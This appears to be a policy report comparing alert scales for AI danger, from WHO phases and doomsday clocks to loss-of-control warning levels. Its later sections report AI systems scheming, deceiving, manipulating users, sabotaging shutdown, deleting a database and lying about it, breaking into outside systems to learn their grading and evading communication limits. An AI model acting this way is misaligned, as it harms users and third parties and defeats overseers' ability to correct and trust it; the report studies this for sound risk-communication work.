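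WHO's committee still wanted severity measured, but separately from spread. It recommended using a "basket of indicators", such as hospital admissions, deaths and pressure on health services, and stating the uncertainty. Words like "mild" and "moderate" needed numerical definitions, because WHO had used them to describe both individual patients' illnesses and the whole pandemic.

The committee also found that the scale had more phases than distinct responses, and suggested just three: baseline, alert and pandemic. Countries had been using the phases to plan, to describe the world situation and to trigger action at home, and these uses conflicted. Some governments took emergency measures because the global phase had risen, although they had no cases. Countries that the virus reached early found the declarations late, while others found them premature. In 2013 WHO replaced the numbered phases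 with four broader ones and told governments to base their actions on their own national risk assessments.

### International health emergencies

WHO's Director-General can also declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an alert that was either on or off until recently. It applies to an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The first declaration was for H1N1 on 25 April 2009, while the influenza scale was still at phase 3. WHO's committee thought the organisation had set a rather high threshold for declarations, since cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia could both have qualified in 2010.

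A yes-or-no alarm doesn't let advisers express a growing danger. In January 2020, WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus split over whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General declared one only a week later, on the 30th. Many governments then did little until WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal standing under WHO's rules. An independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month.

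Governments responded by adding a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", which is meant to give a stronger warning (Think Global Health). The amended rules took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The United States formally rejected them (South Centre, 2025), so they don't bind it.

The definition, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires an existing international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must have spread widely across several countries, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid and equitable international action involving the whole of government and society. Including the disease's consequences corrects the main fault of phase 6, which left them out. The 2009 pandemic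 would probably not have qualified, since hospitals in most countries coped. Because a high risk is enough, a declaration can also come before the damage is done. But the definition gives no numbers, so experts could still disagree about whether a disease meets it.

### Rules for a new scale

Officials should define what an alert level measures, because people will otherwise supply their own meaning. In October 1973 American officials raised DEFCON, the military readiness scale, to 3, mainly to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East. When the news got out, reporters asked whether the Nixon government had staged the alert to distract from the Watergate scandal. They were looking for a threat to match the number, but the move was largely a signal. Schneier also matches DEFCON to threat, by pairing its five levels with the five terrorism colours. Publishers of an AI scale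 could avoid this confusion by printing a definition beside each number, for example "level 3: criminals using AI are likely to cause a regional blackout within twelve months".

Each level should also change what somebody does. The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema, adopted in 2016, rates incidents from 0, for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to 5, for an imminent threat to widespread critical services, government stability or American lives. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant", and federal agencies normally form a joint group to coordinate the response. The FBI leads on pursuing the attackers, DHS on helping the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence support.

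The agencies formed such a group in December 2020, after Russian hackers had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. They didn't have to decide during the crisis who was in charge. AI incidents could easily involve energy, health and security officials at once, so a scale that named the lead agency for each danger would save time even if officials disagreed about the level.

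An expiry date is most justified where evidence goes out of date quickly, as it does with AI. The temporary recommendations that WHO issues in an emergency expire after three months unless it renews them. An AI level could follow the same rule, with an extra review whenever a much more capable model appears. But the gaps in American bulletins show that a lapse must not be mistaken for a lower threat. If the publisher misses the date, the display should change to "no current assessment" and the precautions should stay in place until someone makes a new assessment.

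Analysts who lower a threat level risk being blamed if an attack follows. Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered the level in May 2005, when it was still secret, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2006 that the reduction had not been unreasonable and was unlikely to have made the emergency services less alert. Analysts need that kind of protection from blame, or they will not lower levels.

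Written conditions for lowering a level would also help. An AI threat level for electricity networks might fall once operators have fixed the weaknesses that models exploited and outside testers have tried to break in and failed. Six months without an attack should count for less, because attackers may still be preparing.

Analysts should set the level, and politicians should decide how to respond. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that two cabinet colleagues pressed for a higher terrorism level just before the 2004 presidential election, and that he wondered whether politics was the reason. The level did not change. Earlier that year, the sociologist Robb Willer had found that the president's approval rating rose by nearly three points on average after a terrorism warning, so even an honest increase would have looked suspicious.

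Independent experts can still lose public trust if they work in secret. WHO withheld the names of its 2009 emergency committee members to protect them from lobbying, which made people suspect that WHO had something to hide. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO published these only when the pandemic was over. Some members were uncomfortable that their scientific conclusions had political and financial effects, and suggested separate groups for scientific and policy advice.

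WHO was more open in July 2022, when its advisers on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency. The Director-General declared one anyway and announced the split, so critics could see that he had overruled the experts.

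## Can AI danger be shown as one clock time, colour or number?

The alert systems for terrorism and disease each cover one kind of danger. AI could do harm in many ways, from a wave of fraud to human extinction, so a single public level has to put very different dangers on one scale. People have tried this with a clock face, colours and numbers.

### Clocks

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight stands for a human-made global catastrophe. The artist who drew the first clock set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right on the cover, and every later setting has been adjusted from there. The magazine's editor chose the settings until 1973. Since then, a board of scientists and security specialists has chosen them by discussing nuclear weapons,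 climate change and, more recently, biological threats and new technologies such as AI. Members consider whether humanity is safer than it was a year ago and in earlier decades, then agree on a time without using a formula.

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The clock is meant to attract attention, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, used the new figure in the headline of its newsletter, *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026).

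The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, covers only AI. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that acts outside human control, becomes dangerous to humanity. IMD's staff judge how well AI systems reason and solve problems (sophistication), how well they work without people (autonomy), and how far they can act on the world, for example through robots, power grids or weapons (execution). The danger comes from the combination, since an AI that spots a weakness in the financial markets can do little harm if it cannot trade on it. The staff also consider regulation, which could slow the clock or turn it back. They follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, add expert opinions, and choose a time.

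IMD's clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD moved it forward three minutes that December (IMD, 2024) and later another two. The largest single move, four minutes, brought it to 20 minutes to midnight in September 2025 (IMD, 2025). IMD set it at 18 in March 2026 (IMD, 2026), and it was still there in early September, after that summer's incidents in which AI agents planted or tried to plant malicious code on real systems.

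It is hard to say what a minute on IMD's AI Safety Clock measures. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight around August 2028. But IMD calls the reading symbolic and says it doesn't claim to predict uncontrolled AI, so a minute is neither a length of time nor a probability. IMD's clock puts AI 18 minutes from midnight, while the Doomsday Clock, which includes AI among its dangers, puts the world less than a minute and a half away. The two readings are compatible only because each clock defines midnight and a minute differently.

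IMD's reasons for moving its clock don't make the time much easier to interpret. It attributed the March change to the release of four leading models in 25 days, the spread of AI agents through ordinary office software, and the growing military use of AI. It also mentioned chip deals, job cuts and humanoid robot sales, which have much less to do with losing control of AI. It noted that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI law while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their restrictions. Presumably the European law counted in favour of safety, but nobody outside IMD can tell whether the clock would have gone to 17 without it.

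Neither twenty quiet years nor a disaster next week would refute a reading of "18 minutes to midnight". At most, critics can argue that the hand moved in the wrong direction. The hardest case for the Doomsday Clock is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, and it moved back to twelve minutes in 1963 after the two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests. Taken literally, the settings imply that the world was far safer during the crisis than it is today. The Bulletin answers that the clock follows lasting trends, not crises that come and go within weeks. That is reasonable, but it makes the clock useless as a warning of sudden danger.

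Defenders of both clocks say that critics ask too much of a symbol. The Bulletin likens its board to a doctor who weighs test results and symptoms before giving a judgement. IMD says it wants to raise awareness through the mainstream media without causing alarm, and that its numbers should highlight trends and start discussions, not dictate policy. By that standard, a clock succeeds if people talk about the danger and then act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. A clock near midnight is that kind of message, since it doesn't show where or when the harm would happen, or to whom.

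IMD could keep its clock and make it easier to test. It has already listed developments that might move the hand next, such as AI agents that run continuously across several organisations with hardly any human oversight, or models that start to plan far ahead or coordinate with other AI systems. If IMD defined those events precisely and said in advance how many minutes each would move the hand, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rules.

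### Colours

Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, complain that the Doomsday Clock communicates only emotional impact. They propose a six-colour scale modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids. Each colour has a range of probabilities that the danger will make humanity extinct within 100 years, and a matching amount of effort taken from an earlier classification by the risk researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

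| Colour | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Example | Matching effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | None |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | An asteroid like the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction | Minor tax incentives and small programmes |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | The eruption of a supervolcano | Major public investment, or a carbon tax |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects as big as the one that built the atomic bomb |
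| Red | 10–100% | AI that people cannot control | Rationing and sweeping state controls |
| Purple | Imminent | A world war about to begin | An economy on a war footing |

The ranges are wide on purpose. Human extinction can happen only once, so its frequency can't be measured, and the paper treats even the best estimates as accurate only to within about a factor of ten. It also argues that the exact figure rarely matters, because people would prepare in much the same way for an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting as for one with a 25 percent chance. That example conflicts with the paper's own scale, where 5 percent is orange and 25 percent is red, and the matching effort jumps from a very large research project to rationing.

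Turchin and Denkenberger assign smaller disasters a colour based on their chance of leading to extinction. They assume that a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction one time in ten, and a catastrophe with a billion deaths at least one time in a hundred. A 50 percent chance of a billion deaths therefore counts as a 0.5 percent chance of extinction, which is orange. They also suggest moving a danger up one colour if the work to prevent it must happen within about five years. The scale then partly reflects imminence, but it combines urgency and probability in a single colour.

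Their rating of AI shows how much choosing a colour depends on judgement. The main table puts AI at 10 to 100 percent. A second table, which separates the probability of each disaster from its size, puts it at only 1 to 10 percent but assumes it could destroy all life on Earth. AI is red either way, and neither figure is derived from data.

Experts can use a colour scale even when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. They can agree on a colour from what they do know, such as how large the disaster could be and how much prevention it calls for. For AI this may be the only way to use the scale, but it takes away one of the scale's main uses, which is to justify preventive measures. If a minister asked why AI needs sweeping state controls, officials would answer that AI is red. If the minister then asked why it is red, they would have to say that it needs sweeping state controls. The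 colour would record what the experts wanted done without adding evidence for it.

An early critic of the scale objected that people who follow global risks would find six colours simplistic, and that even a curious lay reader might want more. The critic preferred the second table, which shows probability and size separately. The reply was that the United Nations would probably set up a committee on global risks one day, which could use the colours as other bodies use scales for hurricanes and volcanoes. The paper adds that specialists in asteroids, viruses and AI need common ground for comparing their subjects. Both points are fair, but the second table would serve a committee of specialists better, and the colours alone mainly help people who will never look at that table.

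The physicist Tommaso Dorigo has proposed a "Torino scale for AI" on the blogging site Science 2.0. It rates seven threats, from disrupted stock markets to a superintelligent AI with goals of its own, on a scale of 0 to 10. Dorigo estimates how likely each threat is over 10 years, 30 years and longer, and assigns it to one of three severity classes. A threat to humanity's existence scores 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower. Superintelligence therefore scores at least 9 whatever the evidence, whereas on the original Torino scale an asteroid big enough to wreck the planet scores 0 if it is very unlikely to hit. The ratings are meant to get people arguing about the entries, and Dorigo says that they are arbitrary and that nobody should use them to decide where money goes.

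### Severity and likelihood in numbers

Nuclear engineers estimate the severity and likelihood of an accident separately, then combine them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to AI systems. Assessors describe a way a system could cause harm, break it into steps and estimate how likely each step is. For a blackout caused by criminals using AI, they might put the chance that a model has the necessary skill at 80 percent, the chance that criminals then use it for such an attack at 50 percent, and the chance that the attack works at 10 percent. Multiplying the three gives a 4 percent chance of such a blackout.

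The assessors then choose one of six severity levels. Measured in deaths, level 1 starts at one, level 2 at 20, level 3 at 700, level 4 at 40,000, level 5 at 3.5 million and level 6 at 500 million. From level 3 onwards, each threshold is roughly the previous one multiplied by the next Fibonacci number (34, 55, 89 and 144). The widening gaps are meant to reflect how harm from AI can spread from one part of society to another. Parallel columns cover money, jobs, the environment and political upheaval, so a disaster can score highly without killing anyone. Likelihood has its own levels, most of them ten times as probable as the one below. A grid converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

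Broad bands suit events that have never happened, because their probability can't be estimated precisely. But they also hide changes in risk. If new tests proved that models could carry out the intrusion, the 4 percent in the example would rise to 5 percent and the risk level would stay the same. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that reducing a whole system to one number loses critical information about how its risks differ and interact. Their report card therefore gives separate scores for areas such as infrastructure, public health and the economy, although it also gives the highest score as an overall figure.

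Caputo and colleagues base their risk tiers on expected harm, but they accept that this won't work for every danger. They say the severity of loss of control, for example, is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. In such cases they would define the tiers by scenarios. The top tier would be a chosen disaster happening in full, and the lower tiers would be parts of it starting to appear. If that also fails, they would base the tiers on what the model can do. They also want safety buffers that would put a borderline system in the higher tier, with the widest buffers where measurements are poorest and the potential harm is greatest.

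### What 272 experts estimated

A scale of this kind needs estimates, and for AI most of them have to come from experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected them with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 kinds of risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

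For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected within five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe if nothing changes. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With affordable safeguards, both fell to about 12 percent, but five risks were still above 10 percent and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. The experts considered ordinary users and the public most exposed, and AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the danger.

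Adding these percentages up would be a mistake, because the categories overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits at least two of them) and nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. A "catastrophe" could also mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or something like the worldwide collapse of democracy. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths at most. By that measure, the threshold for financial losses is about a hundred times lower than the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match, and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10 percent line.

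The results also show that risks with similar average severity can differ in their chance of catastrophe. The five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 for severity, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 12.8 percent, for false information, to 21.5 percent. A public threat level based on average severity would have treated all five as equal.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, although their typical expectations were close to "substantial" harm, the middle of the scale. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI that pursues its own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime, and they still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. When each expert named their three greatest worries, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists. A single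 headline figure would hide most of this disagreement. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes the uncertainty in the average, and individual experts' estimates were much further apart.

The survey's figures may be too high. People who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But in those tournaments a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the survey, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the definition. The survey also ended before the AI models and incidents of 2026, which might have changed the answers in either direction.

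### One example on every scale

Two hypothetical dangers will exist only for the next five years. One is a 50 percent chance that criminals using AI cause a winter blackout that kills 8,000 people. The other is a 1 in 2 million chance that somebody uses AI to make a disease that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 4,000 for both (8,000 ÷ 2 and 8 billion ÷ 2 million). The table grades both dangers by deaths alone.

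| Scheme | Probable blackout | Very unlikely extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | Too small to be midnight | Would be midnight, but no rule says how far the hand should move |
| IMD clock | No rule | No rule |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Too small for the scale | Green, or yellow because it is near |
| Dorigo | 4 out of 10 at most | 9 out of 10 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 7 out of 9 | 6 out of 9 |
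| Caputo and colleagues, by expected harm | Same tier as the extinction | Same tier as the blackout |
| Saeri and colleagues, average severity | 2.5 out of 5 | 1.0 out of 5, the minimum |
| Saeri and colleagues, chance of catastrophe | 0 | 0.00005% |

Dorigo ranks the extinction far above the blackout, giving probability little weight when humanity's existence is at stake. In the grid by Wisakanto and colleagues, the blackout ranks slightly higher, with a score of 7. The extinction would score 7 only if it were twice as likely as it is here, which would also double its expected deaths.

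The survey's two measures give opposite rankings, so newspapers could draw opposite headlines from the same answers. Average severity makes the blackout look much worse, because a catastrophe scores only one point more than the level below it, even though it kills a million times as many people in this example. The chance of catastrophe makes the blackout look less serious, because a blackout with 8,000 deaths doesn't count at all on that measure.

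Each of these rankings can be defended. Many people would put extinction first even when the expected deaths are equal, because nobody would be left to recover and there would be no later generations. Others would deal with the blackout first, because it will probably happen and electricity companies already know how to make it less likely. The quality of the evidence also matters. Analysts could defend the 50 percent estimate for the blackout by pointing to past attacks and tests of current models, but the 1 in 2 million estimate for extinction is close to a guess. If the true figure were ten times higher or lower, the expected deaths could be anywhere from 400 to 40,000. That uncertainty alone might push extinction into a higher tier under the rule about safety buffers.

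A publisher could avoid most of the problems of a single grade by printing the probability and size of each danger side by side, with a range for each. If it has to publish a single grade, it must decide how much extra weight to give to extinction and to poor evidence. It should print those weights next to the grade so that readers who disagree with them can work out their own grade.

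## How would warning levels for loss of human control work?

Nobody can calculate the probability that people will lose control of an AI system, but researchers can record cases of AI systems misbehaving in ways that might lead to loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based a scale on such a record in February 2026. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, and the level rises as evidence of misbehaviour accumulates.

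### Intelligence warning

American intelligence analysts developed the underlying method, called indications and warning, during the Cold War to get early notice of missile launches and troop movements. It relies on attacks taking preparation. An army must bring up troops, fuel and ammunition before it invades. In peacetime, analysts can list those steps, assign people to watch for each one, and agree on a response. Each step on the list is an indicator, and evidence that a step is under way, such as a photograph of fuel trucks near the border, is an indication. Security specialists later used the method to look for signs that hackers were preparing an attack.

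Analysts can see the indications and still misread them. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli military intelligence watched the Egyptian army gather along the Suez Canal and decided that it was an exercise. Egypt attacked on 6 October. Similarly, Mariami Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismiss troubling behaviour in working AI products as "glitches".

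The method is better suited to tracking armies than AI. Analysts knew from past wars what mobilisation looks like, but nobody has seen people lose control of an advanced AI system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence that AI has this potential. Their indicators therefore come from theory and from smaller failures, which may not lead to loss of control. Armies also take days or weeks to assemble, while an AI agent could go from the first sign of trouble to serious harm in minutes.

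The scale came out of four closed meetings of AI companies, safety researchers, academics and policy experts between April and October 2025. The institute also interviewed AI researchers and engineers, and ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a simulated crisis. The exercises suggested that policymakers had little idea of what losing control of an AI system would involve. Co-author Ritika Verma explains in the Q&A that the levels follow the way incidents tend to unfold, first in research, then in products, and eventually across whole systems. This is a sensible way to draft a scale, but Verma and her co-authors do not report a trial in which separate teams graded the same evidence, so it is unclear whether two teams would choose the same level.

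### Seven indicators

The paper defines seven indicators and describes eleven kinds of documented behaviour as indications. The table pairs each indicator with an example from the paper, if there is one.

| Indicator | What to watch for | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | An AI system secretly pursues goals its operators don't want while appearing to comply | In a test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overwrote new instructions to keep its existing goals |
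| Manipulation | It targets susceptible people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control | Models learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible and behaved properly with the rest |
| Deception | It creates false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight, so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out |
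| Self-preservation | It resists shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond what its operators allowed | None under this heading |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a wrong goal that happened to work in training | A game-playing agent kept running to the right-hand end of the level, where the coins used to be, after researchers had moved them |
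| Model and behaviour drift | It gradually becomes less safe after release | ChatGPT's behaviour changed during 2023 |

The shutdown result is strong because researchers ran many trials, and clearer instructions reduced the sabotage without ending it in every model. The drift example is weaker because the 2023 study compared March and June versions of ChatGPT's models. The changes may have come from OpenAI's updates, so they don't show that a model decays through use.

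The paper also counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of 7,700 AI-generated files. But human programmers write insecure code too. If ordinary bugs count as signs of losing control, everyday products will always contain plenty of them, and the warning level will be a poor measure of the danger.

According to the paper, all seven indicators have appeared in practice, but it assigns none of its examples to unauthorised resource acquisition. Some of these would fit, such as models that tried to copy themselves to another server in a test. The incidents of summer 2026 later provided much clearer cases.

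A larger gap is that all seven indicators describe the AI system's behaviour, but control can also fail because people stop paying attention. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as an engineering problem in which a controller has to keep a system within set limits. An AI system can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still end up outside those limits. For example, if engineers at an electricity company approve an AI system's recommendations without reading them because the first thousand were right, the company has lost much of its control over the network, even though the AI system has not schemed, deceived anyone or resisted shutdown.

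### The six levels

The criteria distinguish research and testing from "production", which means ordinary use in the real world.

| Level | Colour and name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Green, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests; and/or none detected in production |
| 2 | Yellow, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or sporadic behaviour in deployed systems |
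| 3 | Orange, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Red, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
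| 5 | Black, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; and/or an AI system pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, people can still restore control with established safety measures. Verma says in the Q&A that at level 4 this ability may start to break down. In their chart of the levels, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make the stronger claim that anything above the boundary requires "destructive measures".

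Levels 1 to 3 work much like the influenza phases of 2009, because they mostly record where a behaviour has appeared and how often. Harm becomes a criterion only at level 4, so officials could declare level 3 after many trivial incidents, and the public would probably assume that the higher number meant greater harm.

The paper describes three limits of its framework. First, future systems may escape control in ways that nobody has listed. Second, a dangerous system may already be in use at scale by level 4. Third, AI systems act faster than people can respond, so at the highest levels there may be too little time to contain them.

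They declined to say which of the six levels applied in February 2026, explaining that this was outside the scope of their research. But they reported indications in production, which rules out levels 0 and 1, so the level was at least 2 when they published. In August 2026, the institute rated that summer's incidents collectively at level 2.

### Grading the outcome instead

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research had published a different scheme three months earlier. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade the result of an AI failure by its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the failure affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has set in motion. By this definition, a house fire no longer persists once it has been put out, even if the house is in ruins.

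The scheme has three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, and its main example is extinction.

Stix and colleagues arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works on AI risk. They found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded, including blackouts, engineered pandemics and a war, and four ended in extinction. None was a deviation, and the lowest damage estimate was about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues concluded that researchers don't normally use "loss of control" for the small failures that already happen.

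Apollo's scheme sets the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at a cost of $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 American government assessment, which used it to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national event. But the same assessment set the threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at only $100 million. A $500 million blackout caused by an AI system would therefore count as a deviation under Apollo's scheme, although the loss would be well above the government's threshold for an attack on infrastructure.

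To plot the scenarios, the authors turned each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, and the extinction scenarios score at or near 100. The logarithm lets very different disasters fit on one chart, but it also makes small ones look large, so a mistake that costs $1 million still scores 41.

A more serious problem is that the paper uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both. The paper treats the two as roughly equivalent for the 12 scenarios, but they can differ greatly. An AI agent might copy itself to thousands of home computers, where nobody could remove it, and do almost no damage. People would clearly have lost control of it, but it would count as a deviation on a scale based on cost.

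An event from 2025 shows how much the two schemes differ. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this event. It therefore meets three of the criteria for level 4, because it combines three indicators, involves concealment and caused measurable harm. Stix and colleagues call the same event a deviation, because the damage was small and the company could easily regain control.

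These judgements are compatible, because the institute grades how much evidence of dangerous behaviour has accumulated and Apollo grades how bad the outcome was. An incident in which an AI system deletes a database can cause only a minor loss and still show that the system will hide its mistakes. Stix and colleagues accept this, and suggest that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. But a high evidence level doesn't mean the worst outcome is close. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international group of experts judged in February 2026, the month the institute published its scale, that current systems lacked the capabilities for full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

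A public scale could combine the two schemes. The institute's levels don't specify which outcome the evidence is about, so a reader can't tell whether level 3 is a warning of more deleted databases or of human extinction. A publisher could instead announce "level 3 for bounded loss of control" and give strict loss of control a separate, probably lower, level.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, four leading AI companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported four such incidents, all after a configuration error, including the one in which a model planted a malicious software package. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that they were in real systems. It found no attempt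 at concealment in any of the four.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, hundreds of AI agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, 2026). Some other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

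The grading below is this report's, not the institute's. It applies the published criteria only to these incidents, and the result depends heavily on interpretation.

| | Every criterion for a level must be met | Any one criterion is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tests never count as production | Level 1 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Entering a real outside system counts as production | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 |

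The first choice is whether incidents during a test can count as production. It makes more sense to count these as production, although the companies were running controlled evaluations, which points to level 1. Tests are treated separately because a laboratory is meant to protect everyone outside it. Here the controls failed, and the models entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

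The second choice is how to read "and/or". The criteria for level 4 are mostly separated by semicolons, with "and/or" before the last. If one criterion is enough, a single case with measurable harm puts the whole world at level 4. If all are necessary, level 4 also requires widespread incidents and strategic concealment, and Anthropic found no concealment in its cases. The same choice decides whether level 3 applies to tests, because the criterion about two indicators doesn't mention production. The break-in at Hugging Face combined at least two indicators, since the agents took access that nobody had given them and pursued their grades instead of the intended task.

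The remaining question is whether the incidents caused harm. Somebody presumably had to spend time cleaning up the outside systems that ran the malicious package. That cost is measurable, and the institute sets no minimum, which makes its threshold for harm too low to be useful. Even without harm, agents that got around restrictions on communicating may have "undermined safety mechanisms", which is another route to level 4. Apollo's threshold is too high to register any of these events. Its scheme would class them all as deviations unless the losses turned out to exceed $1.4 billion.

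Level 3 is the best fit. Models from four companies broke into real systems within one summer, which is a consistent pattern rather than isolated cases. Level 4 seems too high because the companies could still intervene. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, notes that the companies moved quickly to lock their systems down. The institute's lower rating in August was reasonable because some of the incidents became public only in September. But the same facts can support any level from 1 to 4, so a company, a campaigner and a minister could each choose the reading that suited them.

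The scale also cannot show what kind of failure the incidents were. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have largely seen them as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A security engineer might see a failure of containment and want better barriers around the tests. Both explanations fit Anthropic's cases, where a person made the configuration error and the model then acted recklessly, but none of the seven indicators covers the person's mistake.

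### More research, better hiding and late alarms

A warning level based on accumulated evidence can rise just because people look harder. Several findings about the same indicator are enough for level 2, so if five universities repeated the shutdown experiment on an old model, they could raise the level from 1 to 2 even though the risk hadn't changed. Counts of incidents in production have a similar problem. Suppose companies record 10 incidents in a million hours of use one year and 20 in four million hours the next. The total has doubled, but the hourly rate has halved. The total matters for the harm to society, while the rate shows whether the systems are behaving better. The institute's criteria mention "greater frequency" without specifying whether this means the total or the rate.

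The authors also don't explain how the level could fall. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed any indications, even in research, so the scale can never return to 0 if old findings count forever. It would help if evidence expired after a set time, or if findings about a model stopped counting once nobody used it.

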